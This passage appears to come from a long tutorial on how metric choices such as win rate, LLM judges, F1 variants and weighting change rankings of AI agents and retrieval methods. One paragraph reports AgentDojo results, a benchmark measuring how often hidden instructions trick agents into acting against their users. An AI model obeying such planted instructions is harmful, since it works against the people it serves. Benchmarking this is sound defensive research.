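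Three of the four ties on FML-bench came from a single task, on which three agents never improved on the starting program and all scored 0.000. The improvement score turns any result worse than the starting program into zero, so these ties may hide differences in how much worse each agent made the program. With so few ties, the tie rule hardly matters. CAR's win rate would rise only from 75.0% to 76.0% if its one tie counted as half a win. The rule would have mattered more on BioXArena if the researchers had kept a task with leaked answers, which would have added ten ties because five of the seven entries scored a perfect 1.000 on it.

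Rounding also does little to prevent wins that could be due to noise. On one FML-bench task, CAR was credited with a win over an agent called OpenEvolve for scoring 0.014 against 0.013, although the standard deviation of OpenEvolve's three runs was 0.005.

### Scale, size and the choice of opponents

An advantage of win rate over an average score is that it depends only on which score is better, so it stays the same under any rescaling that preserves their order. One FML-bench task asks agents to make a language model forget certain training data, and its raw score is a p-value that starts at about $10^{-167}$. Zou and colleagues use the logarithm of this number instead. Taking the logarithm changes any average that includes the task, but every agent still wins the same comparisons. Three of the 18 tasks, including this one, have no natural worst score, and Zou and colleagues warn that the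 average improvement therefore mixes different scales.

Win rate counts a narrow win as much as a huge one. In the seven-agent comparison, AIDE had a higher average improvement than OpenEvolve (0.178 against 0.151) but a lower win rate (49.4% against 52.8%). AIDE's whole lead in the average comes from one privacy task, on which it scored 0.530 and OpenEvolve 0.032. On another task, AIDE beat OpenEvolve by 0.044 to 0.043. A win rate based on these average scores would give the two results equal weight. Someone who needs an agent for privacy work would want to know about the large win, while someone who wants an agent that is usually a little better might reasonably prefer the win rate. Because win rate ignores the size of wins, it can also favor a different agent than F1 does, though this is only one reason the two can differ.

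An agent's pooled win rate also depends on which other agents are in the pool. With six agents, The AI Scientist v2 had a win rate of 58.5% and Autoresearch had 57.4%. After Zou and colleagues added a seventh, both had 56.2%, although neither agent had done anything differently and their average improvements stayed the same.

An agent can also have a higher pooled win rate than another without usually beating it. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, CAR's pooled rate was 75.0% and Autoresearch's was 58.3%, but each had the better score on four of the eight tasks. CAR's lead comes entirely from its results against the other five agents.

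Head-to-head wins sometimes do not produce a consistent order. According to the average scores in FML-bench, Autoresearch beats The AI Scientist v2 by nine tasks to eight, with one tie, and The AI Scientist v2 beats OpenEvolve by eleven to six, with one tie. But OpenEvolve beats Autoresearch by ten to eight. This cycle is possible because each pair of agents has its own set of tasks on which one agent is ahead. An average score can't produce a cycle because it ranks every agent by a single number.

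Pooling the comparisons restores a ranking, but the ranking depends on which agents are included. With only Autoresearch and The AI Scientist v2, Autoresearch leads by 50.0% to 44.4%. With OpenEvolve added, The AI Scientist v2 leads with 52.8%, followed by Autoresearch with 47.2% and OpenEvolve with 44.4%. A researcher who picked the opponents after seeing the scores could therefore rank either Autoresearch or The AI Scientist v2 first.

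This cycle may well be noise. The most lopsided of the three results, eleven to six, has a p-value of 0.33 in the sign test. Comparing each agent's best run instead of its average makes the cycle disappear, with Autoresearch beating both others by ten to eight. But cycles can also be real. Suppose three agents rank A, B, C on a third of the tasks, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of the tasks, and a larger experiment would confirm the cycle.

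### When a language model picks the winner

Language models can judge thousands of pairs cheaply, but their choices may depend on things other than quality. Some of the clearest evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using relevant passages retrieved from a collection of documents. GraphRAG methods first turn the collection into a network of people, places, ideas and the links between them, then search that network. Researchers have often evaluated these methods by asking a language model to pick the better of two answers, always showing the same method's answer first.

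Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tested this procedure by having LightRAG, a popular GraphRAG method, answer the same questions twice. A fair comparison of the two sets should have come out about even. Instead, the judge favored the answers shown first (position bias), and the win rates could differ by more than 30 percentage points. After correcting for order, they found that the judge also favored longer answers (length bias). An extra 25 tokens, in answers that averaged about 200, could produce a gap of more than 50 points.

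Zeng and colleagues then controlled for order and length and compared plain retrieval with another method, FastGraphRAG, five times on the same questions. Each method won two trials, and one was a tie. They call this trial bias, although it is closer to random noise because it doesn't consistently favor either method. A single trial could have shown either method winning or a tie.

These effects can add up. In a single trial comparing two sets of LightRAG answers, with the longer set shown first, GPT-4o mini as the judge favored the longer set by 90% to 10%, even though both came from the same system. Four other language models also favored the longer set.

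To remove these effects, Zeng and colleagues had the judge score each pair in both orders and averaged the scores. They also had the method with the shorter answer write a longer one, and they repeated the whole comparison 25 times. LightRAG had beaten plain retrieval by 72% to 28% under the old procedure, but plain retrieval was slightly ahead under the new one.

The three biases may not explain the whole change, because the new procedure also used different questions, replaced one of the four criteria, asked for numerical scores instead of a winner and allowed ties. LightRAG usually wrote the longer answers and the old procedure always put its answers first, so the biases probably explain a good part of its lead, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the other changes. The comparison of LightRAG with itself is better evidence that the old procedure was unsound, because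 both sides use the same method. That comparison came out about even under the new procedure. Matching the lengths has a drawback, because a method that gives good short answers has to pad them.

The new tie rule also makes the old and new win rates hard to compare. On a collection of agriculture textbooks, LightRAG's developers reported a win rate of 66.7% over plain retrieval, while Zeng and colleagues found 39.1%. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that LightRAG lost more often than it won, because ties count as wins for neither method. In most of Zeng and colleagues' experiments, more than 20% of the comparisons were ties, and with exactly 20% ties, two equally good methods would win 40% each.

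Position bias varies in direction, and its size differs from judge to judge, so a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. In *ASTRA-QA* (2026), one version of LightRAG won 33% of its comparisons with another version when its answer came first, but 47% when its answer came second. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave three small language models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts on a pair were inconsistent in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

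The order of the summaries affects larger models' judgments too. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, asked GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 to compare summaries based on plain retrieval with summaries from two forms of GraphRAG. The local form searches for particular items and their neighbors in a network, and the global form uses summaries of large parts of the network. On a dataset of meetings, GPT-4o judged the local form's summary more comprehensive in 97% of pairs when it came first and in 12% when it came second. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 44% and 12%.

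Even so, the main trends in this study held after Han and colleagues averaged the two orders. On both datasets, both judges rated plain retrieval as more comprehensive than global GraphRAG but less diverse. The size of global GraphRAG's advantage in diversity depended heavily on the judge, with average win rates of 91% and 79% from GPT-4o but only 57% and 54% from GPT-5.4. For local GraphRAG, the choice of judge could change the winner. On the meetings, its average win rate for comprehensiveness was 54% with GPT-4o and 28% with GPT-5.4. Averaging the two orders removes the effect of position but not the effect of the judge's other preferences.

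An average near 50% can also mean that each method wins about half the pairs regardless of answer order, or that the judge mostly picks whichever answer comes first. To separate the two cases, a researcher can count a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and count every other pair as a tie.

Applied to GPT-4o's verdicts on the meetings, this rule would turn at least 85% of the pairs into ties, because with win rates of 97% and 12%, at most 15% of the pairs can have the same winner both times. Local GraphRAG's win rate would then be between 9% and 12% if a tie counts as a win for neither method, about 54% if it counts as half a win for each, and at least 80% if ties are excluded.

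## F1 and the choices hidden inside it

Win rate records which agent did better on a file, but not how well either one did. F1 compares an agent's reports with the answer key, so it doesn't require an opponent. To calculate it, researchers have to decide how to match reports to bugs, how to average over files and how to treat files without bugs. Papers often omit these decisions.

### From counts to a score

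In the bug-finding experiment, hits are true positives (TP), false alarms are false positives (FP) and misses are false negatives (FN). Precision $P$ is the share of the agent's reports that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of planted bugs that it reports:

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

An agent can get high precision by reporting only its surest find, or full recall by reporting every line. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals:

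$$F_1=\frac{2}{\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{R}}=\frac{2}{\frac{TP+FP}{TP}+\frac{TP+FN}{TP}}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

Suppose a file has ten planted bugs and the agent makes eight reports, six of them right. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60, and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 12/18, or 0.67. The ordinary average of precision and recall is almost the same here, but it differs a lot from F1 when precision and recall are far apart. An agent that makes only one report, which is correct, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.55, while F1 is only 0.18.

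The last form of the equation shows that a false alarm and a miss lower F1 equally. Its denominator is the number of reports plus the number of planted bugs, so one more report adds 1 to it whether the report is right or wrong. An extra report therefore raises F1 on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. That chance has to exceed one in three at an F1 of 0.67, but only one in ten at 0.20, so a weak agent can raise its F1 by reporting things that are probably not bugs.

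Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace the measure to a 1979 textbook on information retrieval by Van Rijsbergen, who wanted a single number for the quality of a document search. His version includes a parameter, $\beta$, for how many times as much importance the user attaches to recall as to precision:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)TP}{(1+\beta^2)TP+\beta^2FN+FP}$$

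F1 is the case $\beta=1$. Because the formula squares $\beta$, a miss weighs four times as much as a false alarm in F2, and a quarter as much in F0.5. The agent with six correct reports out of eight scores higher on F0.5 (0.71) than on F2 (0.63) because its precision is higher than its recall. A team whose developers have to read every report might reasonably choose F0.5, and a team looking for security holes might choose F2. Either choice is suspect if the team makes it after seeing the scores.

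### How common the positives are

When an agent sorts a fixed set of items, its F1 depends partly on how common the target items are. Suppose an agent has to flag the buggy functions among 1,000, and it catches 80% of the buggy ones and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. If half the functions are buggy, it has 400 hits, 50 false alarms and 100 misses, for an F1 of 0.84. If only 5% are buggy, it has 40 hits, 95 false alarms and 10 misses, for an F1 of 0.43. The agent is equally good at telling buggy functions from clean ones in both cases, but in the second there are so many clean functions that most of its flags are wrong.

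In general, if a share $\pi$ of the items are positive, and the agent has recall $R$ and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the negatives, then

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi R}{\pi(1+R)+(1-\pi)f}$$

An agent that flags everything has $R = f = 1$, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. That is 0.67 when half the items are positive, 0.33 when 20% are and 0.10 when 5% are. An agent can therefore score 0.67 without distinguishing buggy functions from clean ones. On the balanced set, an agent that catches half the buggy functions and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones scores 0.63, less than if it had flagged everything. Readers need the flag-everything score to judge a result like this.

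In an experiment with planted bugs, the researcher chooses how many bugs to put in each file, and that choice affects F1. An agent that finds 60% of the planted bugs and makes four false alarms per file has an F1 of 0.50 with five bugs in each file and 0.60 with ten. It is still fair to compare the F1 of two agents on the same files, but usually not to compare either one with a score from another experiment.

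### What F1 leaves out

A true negative (TN) is a clean item that the agent correctly leaves alone. The formula for F1 does not include true negatives, which makes sense for an open search, because nobody can say how many non-bugs a file contains. When the agent sorts a fixed set of items, however, true negatives are easy to count and may matter a great deal. Christen and colleagues give three results on the same 1,000 items, of which 300 are positive:

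| Hits | Misses | False alarms | True negatives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 100 | 600 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 195 | 105 | 12 | 688 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 280 | 20 | 148 | 552 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

If the positives are patients with cancer, the second method misses 105 of them and the third misses 20, but the third sends 148 healthy people for further tests, compared with 12 for the second. Because F1 doesn't show these differences, Christen and colleagues advise researchers never to report it without precision and recall.

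Researchers may also need the false-positive rate, the share of negatives that the agent wrongly flags. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) evaluates a system that looks for defective tasks in coding benchmarks, where each false positive removes a good task. Besides F1, it reports average false-positive rates of 3.3% for unclear task descriptions and 15.1% for inadequate tests.

Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics*, used different metrics for two tasks. Their agent checked 50 synthetic recordings of noise inside a car, half of which had faults. They used balanced accuracy for the yes-or-no question of whether a recording was faulty, averaging the shares of faulty and clean recordings that the agent judged correctly. They used F1 when the agent had to name the faults, because true negatives are well defined only for the yes-or-no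 question.

### Averaging over files and classes

With several files, a researcher can add up the counts and calculate F1 once, or calculate F1 for each file and take the mean. The first is micro F1 (or pooled F1) and the second is macro F1. *Ca-MCF* (2026) writes out both for $L$ labels, and the same formulas work for $L$ files:

$$F_{\text{micro}}=\frac{2\sum_j TP_j}{2\sum_j TP_j+\sum_j FP_j+\sum_j FN_j},\qquad F_{\text{macro}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{2TP_j}{2TP_j+FP_j+FN_j}$$

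Suppose one file has 20 planted bugs, and the agent finds 18 of them with two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.90. Another file has two bugs, and the agent finds one with three false alarms, for an F1 of 0.33. Macro F1 weights the two files equally and comes to 0.62, while micro F1 weights every bug equally and comes to 0.83, because most of the bugs are in the first file. The choice between them can change which agent scores higher, as a 20-file example in the next section shows.

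The term "macro F1" doesn't specify what the researcher averaged over. *Statistical Topic Models for Multi-Label Document Classification* (2011) notes that researchers have traditionally averaged over labels, but it also averages over documents. In the bug-finding experiment, macro F1 could be the mean F1 over files or over types of bug.

Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a model to tell which of five coding agents had written a proposed code change. OpenAI Codex had written 64.9% of the 33,580 changes and Claude Code 1.4%. The model's F1 was 0.98 for Codex but 0.56 for Claude Code. Its macro F1 was 0.840, while its weighted F1, which weights each class by its size, was 0.957.

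Ghaleb also compared this model with a more conventional one based on decision trees. His model scored higher on weighted F1 (0.957 to 0.954) but lower on macro F1 (0.840 to 0.854). Both differences were statistically significant, and he reported the result as mixed.

Two formulas also share the name macro F1. One is the mean of the separate F1 scores, as above. The other averages precision and recall separately, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Suppose an agent reports one of ten bugs in the first file with no false alarms, then finds the only bug in the second file but raises nine false alarms. Its F1 is 0.18 on each file, so the first formula gives 0.18. Its precision and recall both average 0.55, so the second gives 0.55.

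Opitz and Burst (2019) proved in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first, and that the gap can be as large as 0.5. The two formulas can also rank systems differently. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the F1 scores, because the other formula gives overly high scores to systems with high precision on some classes and high recall on others. They say researchers should at least state which formula they used.

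Many papers don't define the metric they report. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, examined 42 papers describing language-processing competitions and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. In 73.8%, there was no argument for choosing it, or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard". One competing team learned too late that the organizers had used a different definition of macro F1 from its own. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* looked at dozens of papers that test a system on several parts of a dataset in turn. These papers combined the F1 scores in different ways, and most did not explain how.

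### Clean files, near misses and failed runs

If a file has no bugs and the agent reports none, F1 is 0/0, so the researcher has to decide how to score the file. Suppose 10 of 40 files are clean, and an agent reports nothing on them and averages an F1 of 0.60 on the other 30. Its macro F1 is 0.45 if each clean file scores 0, 0.60 if the researcher leaves the clean files out, and 0.70 if each clean file scores 1.

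These conventions also treat false alarms differently. If the agent instead makes one false alarm on every clean file, its F1 on each is 0. Its macro F1 stays the same under the first two rules but falls from 0.70 to 0.45 under the third. The first two rules therefore don't reward the agent for staying silent on clean files, while the third lowers the score as much for one false alarm on a file as for twenty. Micro F1 mostly avoids the problem. In the pooled scores that Hildenbrand and colleagues used, a clean recording that the agent marks as clean adds nothing, and each false alarm adds one false positive.

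Researchers also need a rule for scoring near misses. If an agent reports a bug on line 40 and the planted bug is on line 41, the report counts as both a false alarm and a miss under a strict rule, so the agent would have scored better by reporting nothing. In the earlier example, with six hits, two false alarms and four misses, accepting one near miss as a hit raises F1 from 0.67 to 0.78. Hildenbrand and colleagues counted a report as a hit only if it gave the right type of fault and a time interval within a fixed tolerance. A researcher who sets the tolerance after reading the reports can easily favor one agent without meaning to.

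If each planted bug can match only one report, a second report of the same bug counts as a false alarm. A run that crashes before giving an answer should normally count as missing every bug in the file, because leaving it out would reward an agent for crashing on hard files.

### When a small change of formula changes the winner

Han, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Omni2Web*, tested how much such choices matter. Their benchmark has 918 screen recordings in which a person asks for changes to a web page while pointing with the cursor, as in "move this below that". In one part, 17 models had to turn each recording into a list of explicit instructions, each with an action and a target, such as a particular button. The researchers calculated one F1 for targets and one for actions, averaged the two for each recording, and then averaged over recordings.

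They then rescored the same answers with four other formulas. Recall alone ignores extra instructions, F0.5 penalizes them more than F1 does, and F2 penalizes them less. Joint F1 gives credit only if both the target and the action are right. The table compares each ranking with the original using Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Formula | Leading model | Rank correlation with the original |
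|---|---|---|
| F1 (original) | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 1.000 |
| Recall alone | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.998 |
| F2 | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.998 |
| F0.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.983 |
| Joint F1 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.983 |

All the correlations are at least 0.983, but three different models lead, depending on the formula. The correlations are high because scores on the original metric run from 5.0 to 49.1, and no reasonable formula would move the weakest models to the top. The four best models, however, are within 1.7 points of each other. With 17 models, swapping first and second place lowers the correlation only to 0.998, the same as swapping the last two. The correlation therefore can't be used to tell whether the winner is robust, and a researcher who wants to know has to check which model leads under each formula.

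Gemini leads on F0.5 because its lists are more concise. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so they deserve credit for publishing two defensible formulas under which a competitor wins.

### Intervals from whole tasks

A lead in F1 also needs a confidence interval. No simple formula gives one for micro F1, because it is a ratio of sums, but the bootstrap is a practical alternative. With 40 files, the researcher draws 40 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Keeping every run by both agents on the drawn files, the researcher recalculates each agent's F1 across the whole draw and takes the difference. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

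The researcher has to draw whole files rather than single bugs, because bugs in the same file are not independent. If the files come from only a few projects, the researcher should draw whole projects. Even then, the interval tends to be somewhat too narrow when there are only a few dozen files or projects to draw from.

The recordings in Omni2Web came from 129 web pages, and recordings of the same page share its layout. Han, Xing and colleagues therefore resampled by page, 10,000 times. On F1, the original metric, Qwen led Claude Opus 5 by 0.23 points and came first among all the models in only 55.67% of the samples. In the part of the benchmark where models edited the page directly, Gemini 3.5 Flash led by 3.80 points and came first in 99.99%. Testing on more web pages could show whether Qwen's small lead on F1 is real, but not whether F1 or F0.5 is the better measure.

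### Criticism and alternatives

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls F1 unsuitable for most purposes. His main example is a program that labels words as nouns or verbs. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a program that always labels it a noun has 100% recall and 90% precision for nouns, which gives an F1 of 0.95. Powers found developers raising their F1 by replacing real analysis with this kind of guess. The score also depends on which class the researcher treats as positive, because the same program finds no verbs and would have an F1 of 0 if verbs were the positive class.

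Christen and colleagues object that F1 has no direct meaning. Precision estimates the probability that a flagged item is positive, and recall estimates the probability that the method will flag a positive item, but their harmonic mean doesn't estimate any probability. They compare F1 to a student's grade average, which is useful but doesn't measure a real property such as height. They also find the choice of the harmonic mean arbitrary. Van Rijsbergen argued that users will give up less and less precision for each further gain in recall, but the geometric mean fits that argument too.

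Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2021) proposed a measure with a clearer meaning, F-star:

$$F^*=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

In the bug-finding experiment, F-star is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits, false alarms and misses. The agent with six hits, two false alarms and four misses scores 6/12, or 0.50. F-star always ranks two single results in the same order as F1, but averaging the scores over files can change the order.

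Another objection is that the weights F1 gives to precision and recall depend on the result. F1 equals a weighted average, $wR+(1-w)P$, in which the weight $w$ is $P/(P+R)$. In the table of three methods with the same F1, recall has a weight of 0.59 for the second method and 0.41 for the third. Christen and colleagues consider this a weakness, since it applies a different standard to each method. But the larger weight always goes to the lower of the two numbers, which is why an agent can't make up for very poor recall with perfect precision. The standard is also constant when counted in errors, because F1 gives every miss the same weight as every false alarm.

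The best-known alternative is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between the agent's labels and the true ones:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for guessing, however common the positives are. Chicco and Jurman argued in 2020 that all scientific communities should prefer it to F1 and accuracy. Opitz is less convinced, and shows that MCC can sometimes rise with an additional error and also depends on how common the positives are. For an agent that catches 80% of buggy functions and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, MCC falls from 0.70 when half the functions are buggy to 0.45 when 5% are.

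Balanced accuracy is 0.85 in both cases and 0.50 for an agent that flags everything, so it is better than F1 for comparing results across datasets. But when only 5% of functions are buggy, 95 of the agent's 135 flags are wrong, and a developer who has to check them could not tell this from a score of 0.85. The drop in F1 to 0.43 is useful to the developer if buggy functions are about as rare in their own code.

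MCC and balanced accuracy don't work for an open search, because both need a count of true negatives. Powers himself accepts that F1 is "not unreasonable" when only one class matters, and Christen and colleagues consider it suitable when the negatives are of no interest. An agent that lists the bugs in a file comes close to this case but doesn't match it exactly, because its false alarms still count against it.

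## Why two metrics can rank the same agents differently

Suppose agents A and B each make one pass over 20 files with planted bugs. Fourteen files are small, with two bugs each, and six are large, with twelve each, for a total of 100 bugs. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each agent's result is the same on every file of a given size.

| Agent and file size | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 on the file |
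|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 = 0.667 |
| B, small | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4/5 = 0.800 |
| A, large | 9 | 3 | 3 | 18/24 = 0.750 |
| B, large | 5 | 3 | 7 | 10/20 = 0.500 |

B scores higher on all 14 small files and A on all six large ones, so B's win rate is 14/20, or 70%. B also has the higher mean F1 per file:

$$\text{A: }\frac{14\times0.667+6\times0.750}{20}=0.692,\qquad \text{B: }\frac{14\times0.800+6\times0.500}{20}=0.710$$

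For pooled F1, the researcher adds up the counts first. A has 14 + 54 = 68 hits, 18 false alarms and 14 + 18 = 32 misses. B has 28 + 30 = 58 hits, 14 + 18 = 32 false alarms and 42 misses. Now A is well ahead:

$$\text{A: }\frac{2\times68}{2\times68+18+32}=\frac{136}{186}=0.731,\qquad \text{B: }\frac{2\times58}{2\times58+32+42}=\frac{116}{190}=0.611$$

Both rankings are correct. A developer who opens one of these files at random will usually get a better report from B, while a team that checks every file will find ten more bugs with A and read fewer false alarms.

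B's win rate is weaker evidence than it looks. If the agents were equally likely to win each file, the sign test gives the probability of 14 or more wins for B as

$$\frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=14}^{20}\binom{20}{k}=\frac{60{,}460}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx0.058$$

Doubling this for a two-sided test gives p = 0.115. The bootstrap measures how often the other two leads survive resampling. Files of the same size give the same result, so redraws of 20 files differ only in how many large files they contain. B keeps its lead on mean F1 in the 61% of redraws with at most six large files, and A keeps its lead on pooled F1 in the 96% with at least three.

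### Different weights on the same tasks

The two versions of F1 rank the agents differently because they weight the files differently. Pooled F1 is a weighted average of the F1 scores on each file, and a file's weight is its number of planted bugs plus the agent's number of reports. For A, a small file has a weight of 2 + 1 = 3 and a large one 12 + 12 = 24. The six large files therefore have 77% of the weight in A's pooled F1 and 63% in B's, but only 30% in the mean.

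Public leaderboards have the same problem, because a benchmark may contain many tasks from one project and few from another. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, rescored 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified so that each of the benchmark's 12 code repositories counted equally. An agent built on Claude 4.5 Opus had solved 79.2% of the 500 tasks, and an agent called TRAE had solved 78.8%. With equal weights, TRAE scored 78.0%, the highest of all submissions, and the Claude agent scored 76.8%. The largest change in any submission's score was 12 points.

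Huang also measures how far the weights would have to move to erase a lead. Let $\pi_x^0$ be the original weight of group $x$, and let $d_x$ be the leader's advantage in that group, which is negative where the other agent is better. The "sign-flip radius" is the smallest total change in weights that removes the lead:

$$\rho=\min_{\pi}\sum_x|\pi_x-\pi_x^0|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_x\pi_x d_x\le0$$

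In the 20-file example, B's mean F1 is 0.133 higher than A's on small files and 0.250 lower on large ones. B's overall lead disappears when the share $s$ of large files satisfies $0.133(1-s)=0.250s$, which gives $s = 34.8\%$. The original share is 30%, so the radius is about 0.10, counting both the weight that small files lose and the weight that large files gain. Replacing one small file with a large one would put A ahead, by 0.696 to 0.695. The radius measures how sensitive a result is to the choice of tasks, not the probability that the lead is real.

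Most of the close rankings on SWE-bench Verified were also uncertain. Huang weighted the repositories equally and compared the ten submissions with the highest original scores, which form 45 pairs. He accepted a winner only if the gap was at least two points and its confidence interval excluded zero. By this rule, five pairs had a stable winner, one had a winner that depended on the weights, and 39 were unresolved. After he widened the intervals to account for testing 45 pairs at once, none excluded zero.

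### Counting wins or counting margins

Win rate and mean F1 both weight every file equally, so they can disagree only because win rate ignores the size of each win. They agree in the example because B's 14 small wins add up to 1.87 in F1, while A's six larger wins add up to 1.50. If B found only three bugs in each large file instead of five, with the same three false alarms, its F1 on those files would fall to 0.333 and its mean F1 to 0.660. B would still win 14 of the 20 files, but its mean would be below A's 0.692.

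AIDE's one large win over OpenEvolve had the same effect in the comparison by Zou and colleagues.

An agent's pooled win rate can also change when a rival improves. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) considers a developer who trains a model specifically for one dataset in a benchmark. If that model overtakes a competitor on the dataset, the competitor's mean win rate falls but its average score stays the same.

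### Different rules for success

Two metrics can also differ in which runs they count as successes, or which runs they include. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, scored the same results from AgentDojo under five rules. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can trick an agent into doing something its user didn't ask for, so a lower score is better. Under the published rule, the attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o mini. Under a rule that accounted for whether the agent did the user's own task, the figures were 32.0% and 19.7%, which reversed the ranking. Scoring each model by its worst group of tasks also put GPT-4o mini ahead.

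Claude 3.5 had the lowest score under all five rules, never above 4%, so the claim that it resisted the attacks best is much safer than any claim about second place. Across three detailed audits, including this one, Qin and Tong found 15 pairwise rankings that held under every rule they accepted for their main analysis. Thirteen of these rankings still held after they added rules they considered disputable.

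The source of the labels can also change the ranking. A language model that judges answers has its own biases, and on one benchmark of web agents, its labels ranked a different agent first than expert labels did. A metric can also penalize cost. On a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Huang found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate of four agents, but o4-mini overtook it once the penalty reached about five percentage points for each dollar spent per run.

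### DeepAgents and Codex on 45 tasks

A small experiment shows that a ranking can be easy to reverse. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran several models through four scaffolds on matched tasks. On one benchmark, SWE-bench-45, every configuration attempted each of 45 software-repair tasks four times. With the model MiniMax M3, the scaffold DeepAgents solved 31.11% and Codex CLI 30.56%.

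Those percentages correspond to 56 and 55 successes in 180 runs, so DeepAgents led by a single run. Zhang and colleagues then counted a success only if the run also ended normally and produced a result the evaluator could use. A run that fails this condition can still succeed under the first metric, for instance if the agent fixes the bug and then stops abnormally. Codex stayed at 30.56%, but DeepAgents fell to 25.56%, or 46 successes, because ten of its original 56 came from runs that did not complete properly.

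A third rule counts a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds. Under this rule the two scaffolds tie, with each solving 25 of the 45 tasks.

A developer who will inspect the code anyway may not care how the run ended, so the official score suits them. A company that feeds the output straight into another program may need the stricter rule. But neither lead is reliable. If all 180 runs were independent and the scaffolds were compared without pairing, the standard error of the difference would be almost five points, about the size of Codex's lead under the stricter rule. Computing a proper confidence interval would require resampling whole tasks.

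Across the whole study, the stricter rule lowered the score in 35 of 72 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. But it didn't change the overall order of the four scaffolds, which Zhang and colleagues obtained by combining results from three models and six benchmarks. The reversal between DeepAgents and Codex is therefore a poor reason to prefer either scaffold in general.

Some disagreements between metrics in the same study are far too large for noise to explain. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several simulated days, the model Kimi K2.7 completed 100% of its 400 runs properly with Codex but scored only 11.96 out of 100. With DeepAgents, it completed 53.25% properly and scored 58.65. Codex would therefore rank far ahead of DeepAgents on proper completion but far behind it on work done.

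### Different stopping points

A comparison can also depend on when each agent stops or when its log ends. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a case that compares ways of training a model with reinforcement learning, rather than agent configurations. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, good attempts receive a reward, and training adjusts the model to increase that reward. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Training such a model can become unstable when the choice of subnetworks shifts.

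Verma compared the ordinary method, GRPO, with four attempts to stabilize the training. GSPO changes how the model learns from its attempts, FREEZE stops training the component that chooses subnetworks, and JITTER adds a little noise to that component's inputs. COMBO combines GSPO and JITTER.

GSPO had the highest peak reward during training, at 0.617, followed by JITTER, FREEZE, COMBO and finally GRPO, at −0.951. But COMBO led at step 40 on validation problems kept out of training, with a score of 0.508. Its score rose to 0.653 at step 70 and was 0.652 at step 80, just before Verma ended the run.

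The two rankings measure different things and cover different lengths of training. Verma stopped COMBO at around step 50 because its outputs were becoming less varied, which can be a sign of collapse, and later resumed it. The reward ranking used a log of COMBO that ended near step 49, while the other methods had a budget of 100 steps. The maximum reward can't fall as a run continues, so this favors the longer runs. If the rewards were only independent noise around the same level, a 100-step log would contain a higher maximum than a 49-step log about two thirds of the time (100/149).

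A researcher could separate the two causes by comparing every method's highest training reward over the first 49 steps. If GSPO still led, the choice of metric would explain the disagreement. If COMBO led, the truncated log would explain it. Verma also reports validation scores up to step 80 in one chapter but treats COMBO as comparable only up to step 40 in a later one. If the later chapter is right, COMBO's lead is based on much less evidence.

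Even with equal logs, the validation score would be a better guide than training reward to how well the model solves new problems. Verma makes the same judgment, and warns that training reward can rise without the model's real ability improving.

### Disagreement by chance

Two metrics will sometimes disagree even if neither has a real preference. Suppose the agents are equally good on both metrics. As before, let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the observed differences on the two metrics, measured in standard errors, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. Then one can write them in terms of two independent standard normal variables, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$:

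$$D_1=Z_1,\qquad D_2=rZ_1+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z_2$$

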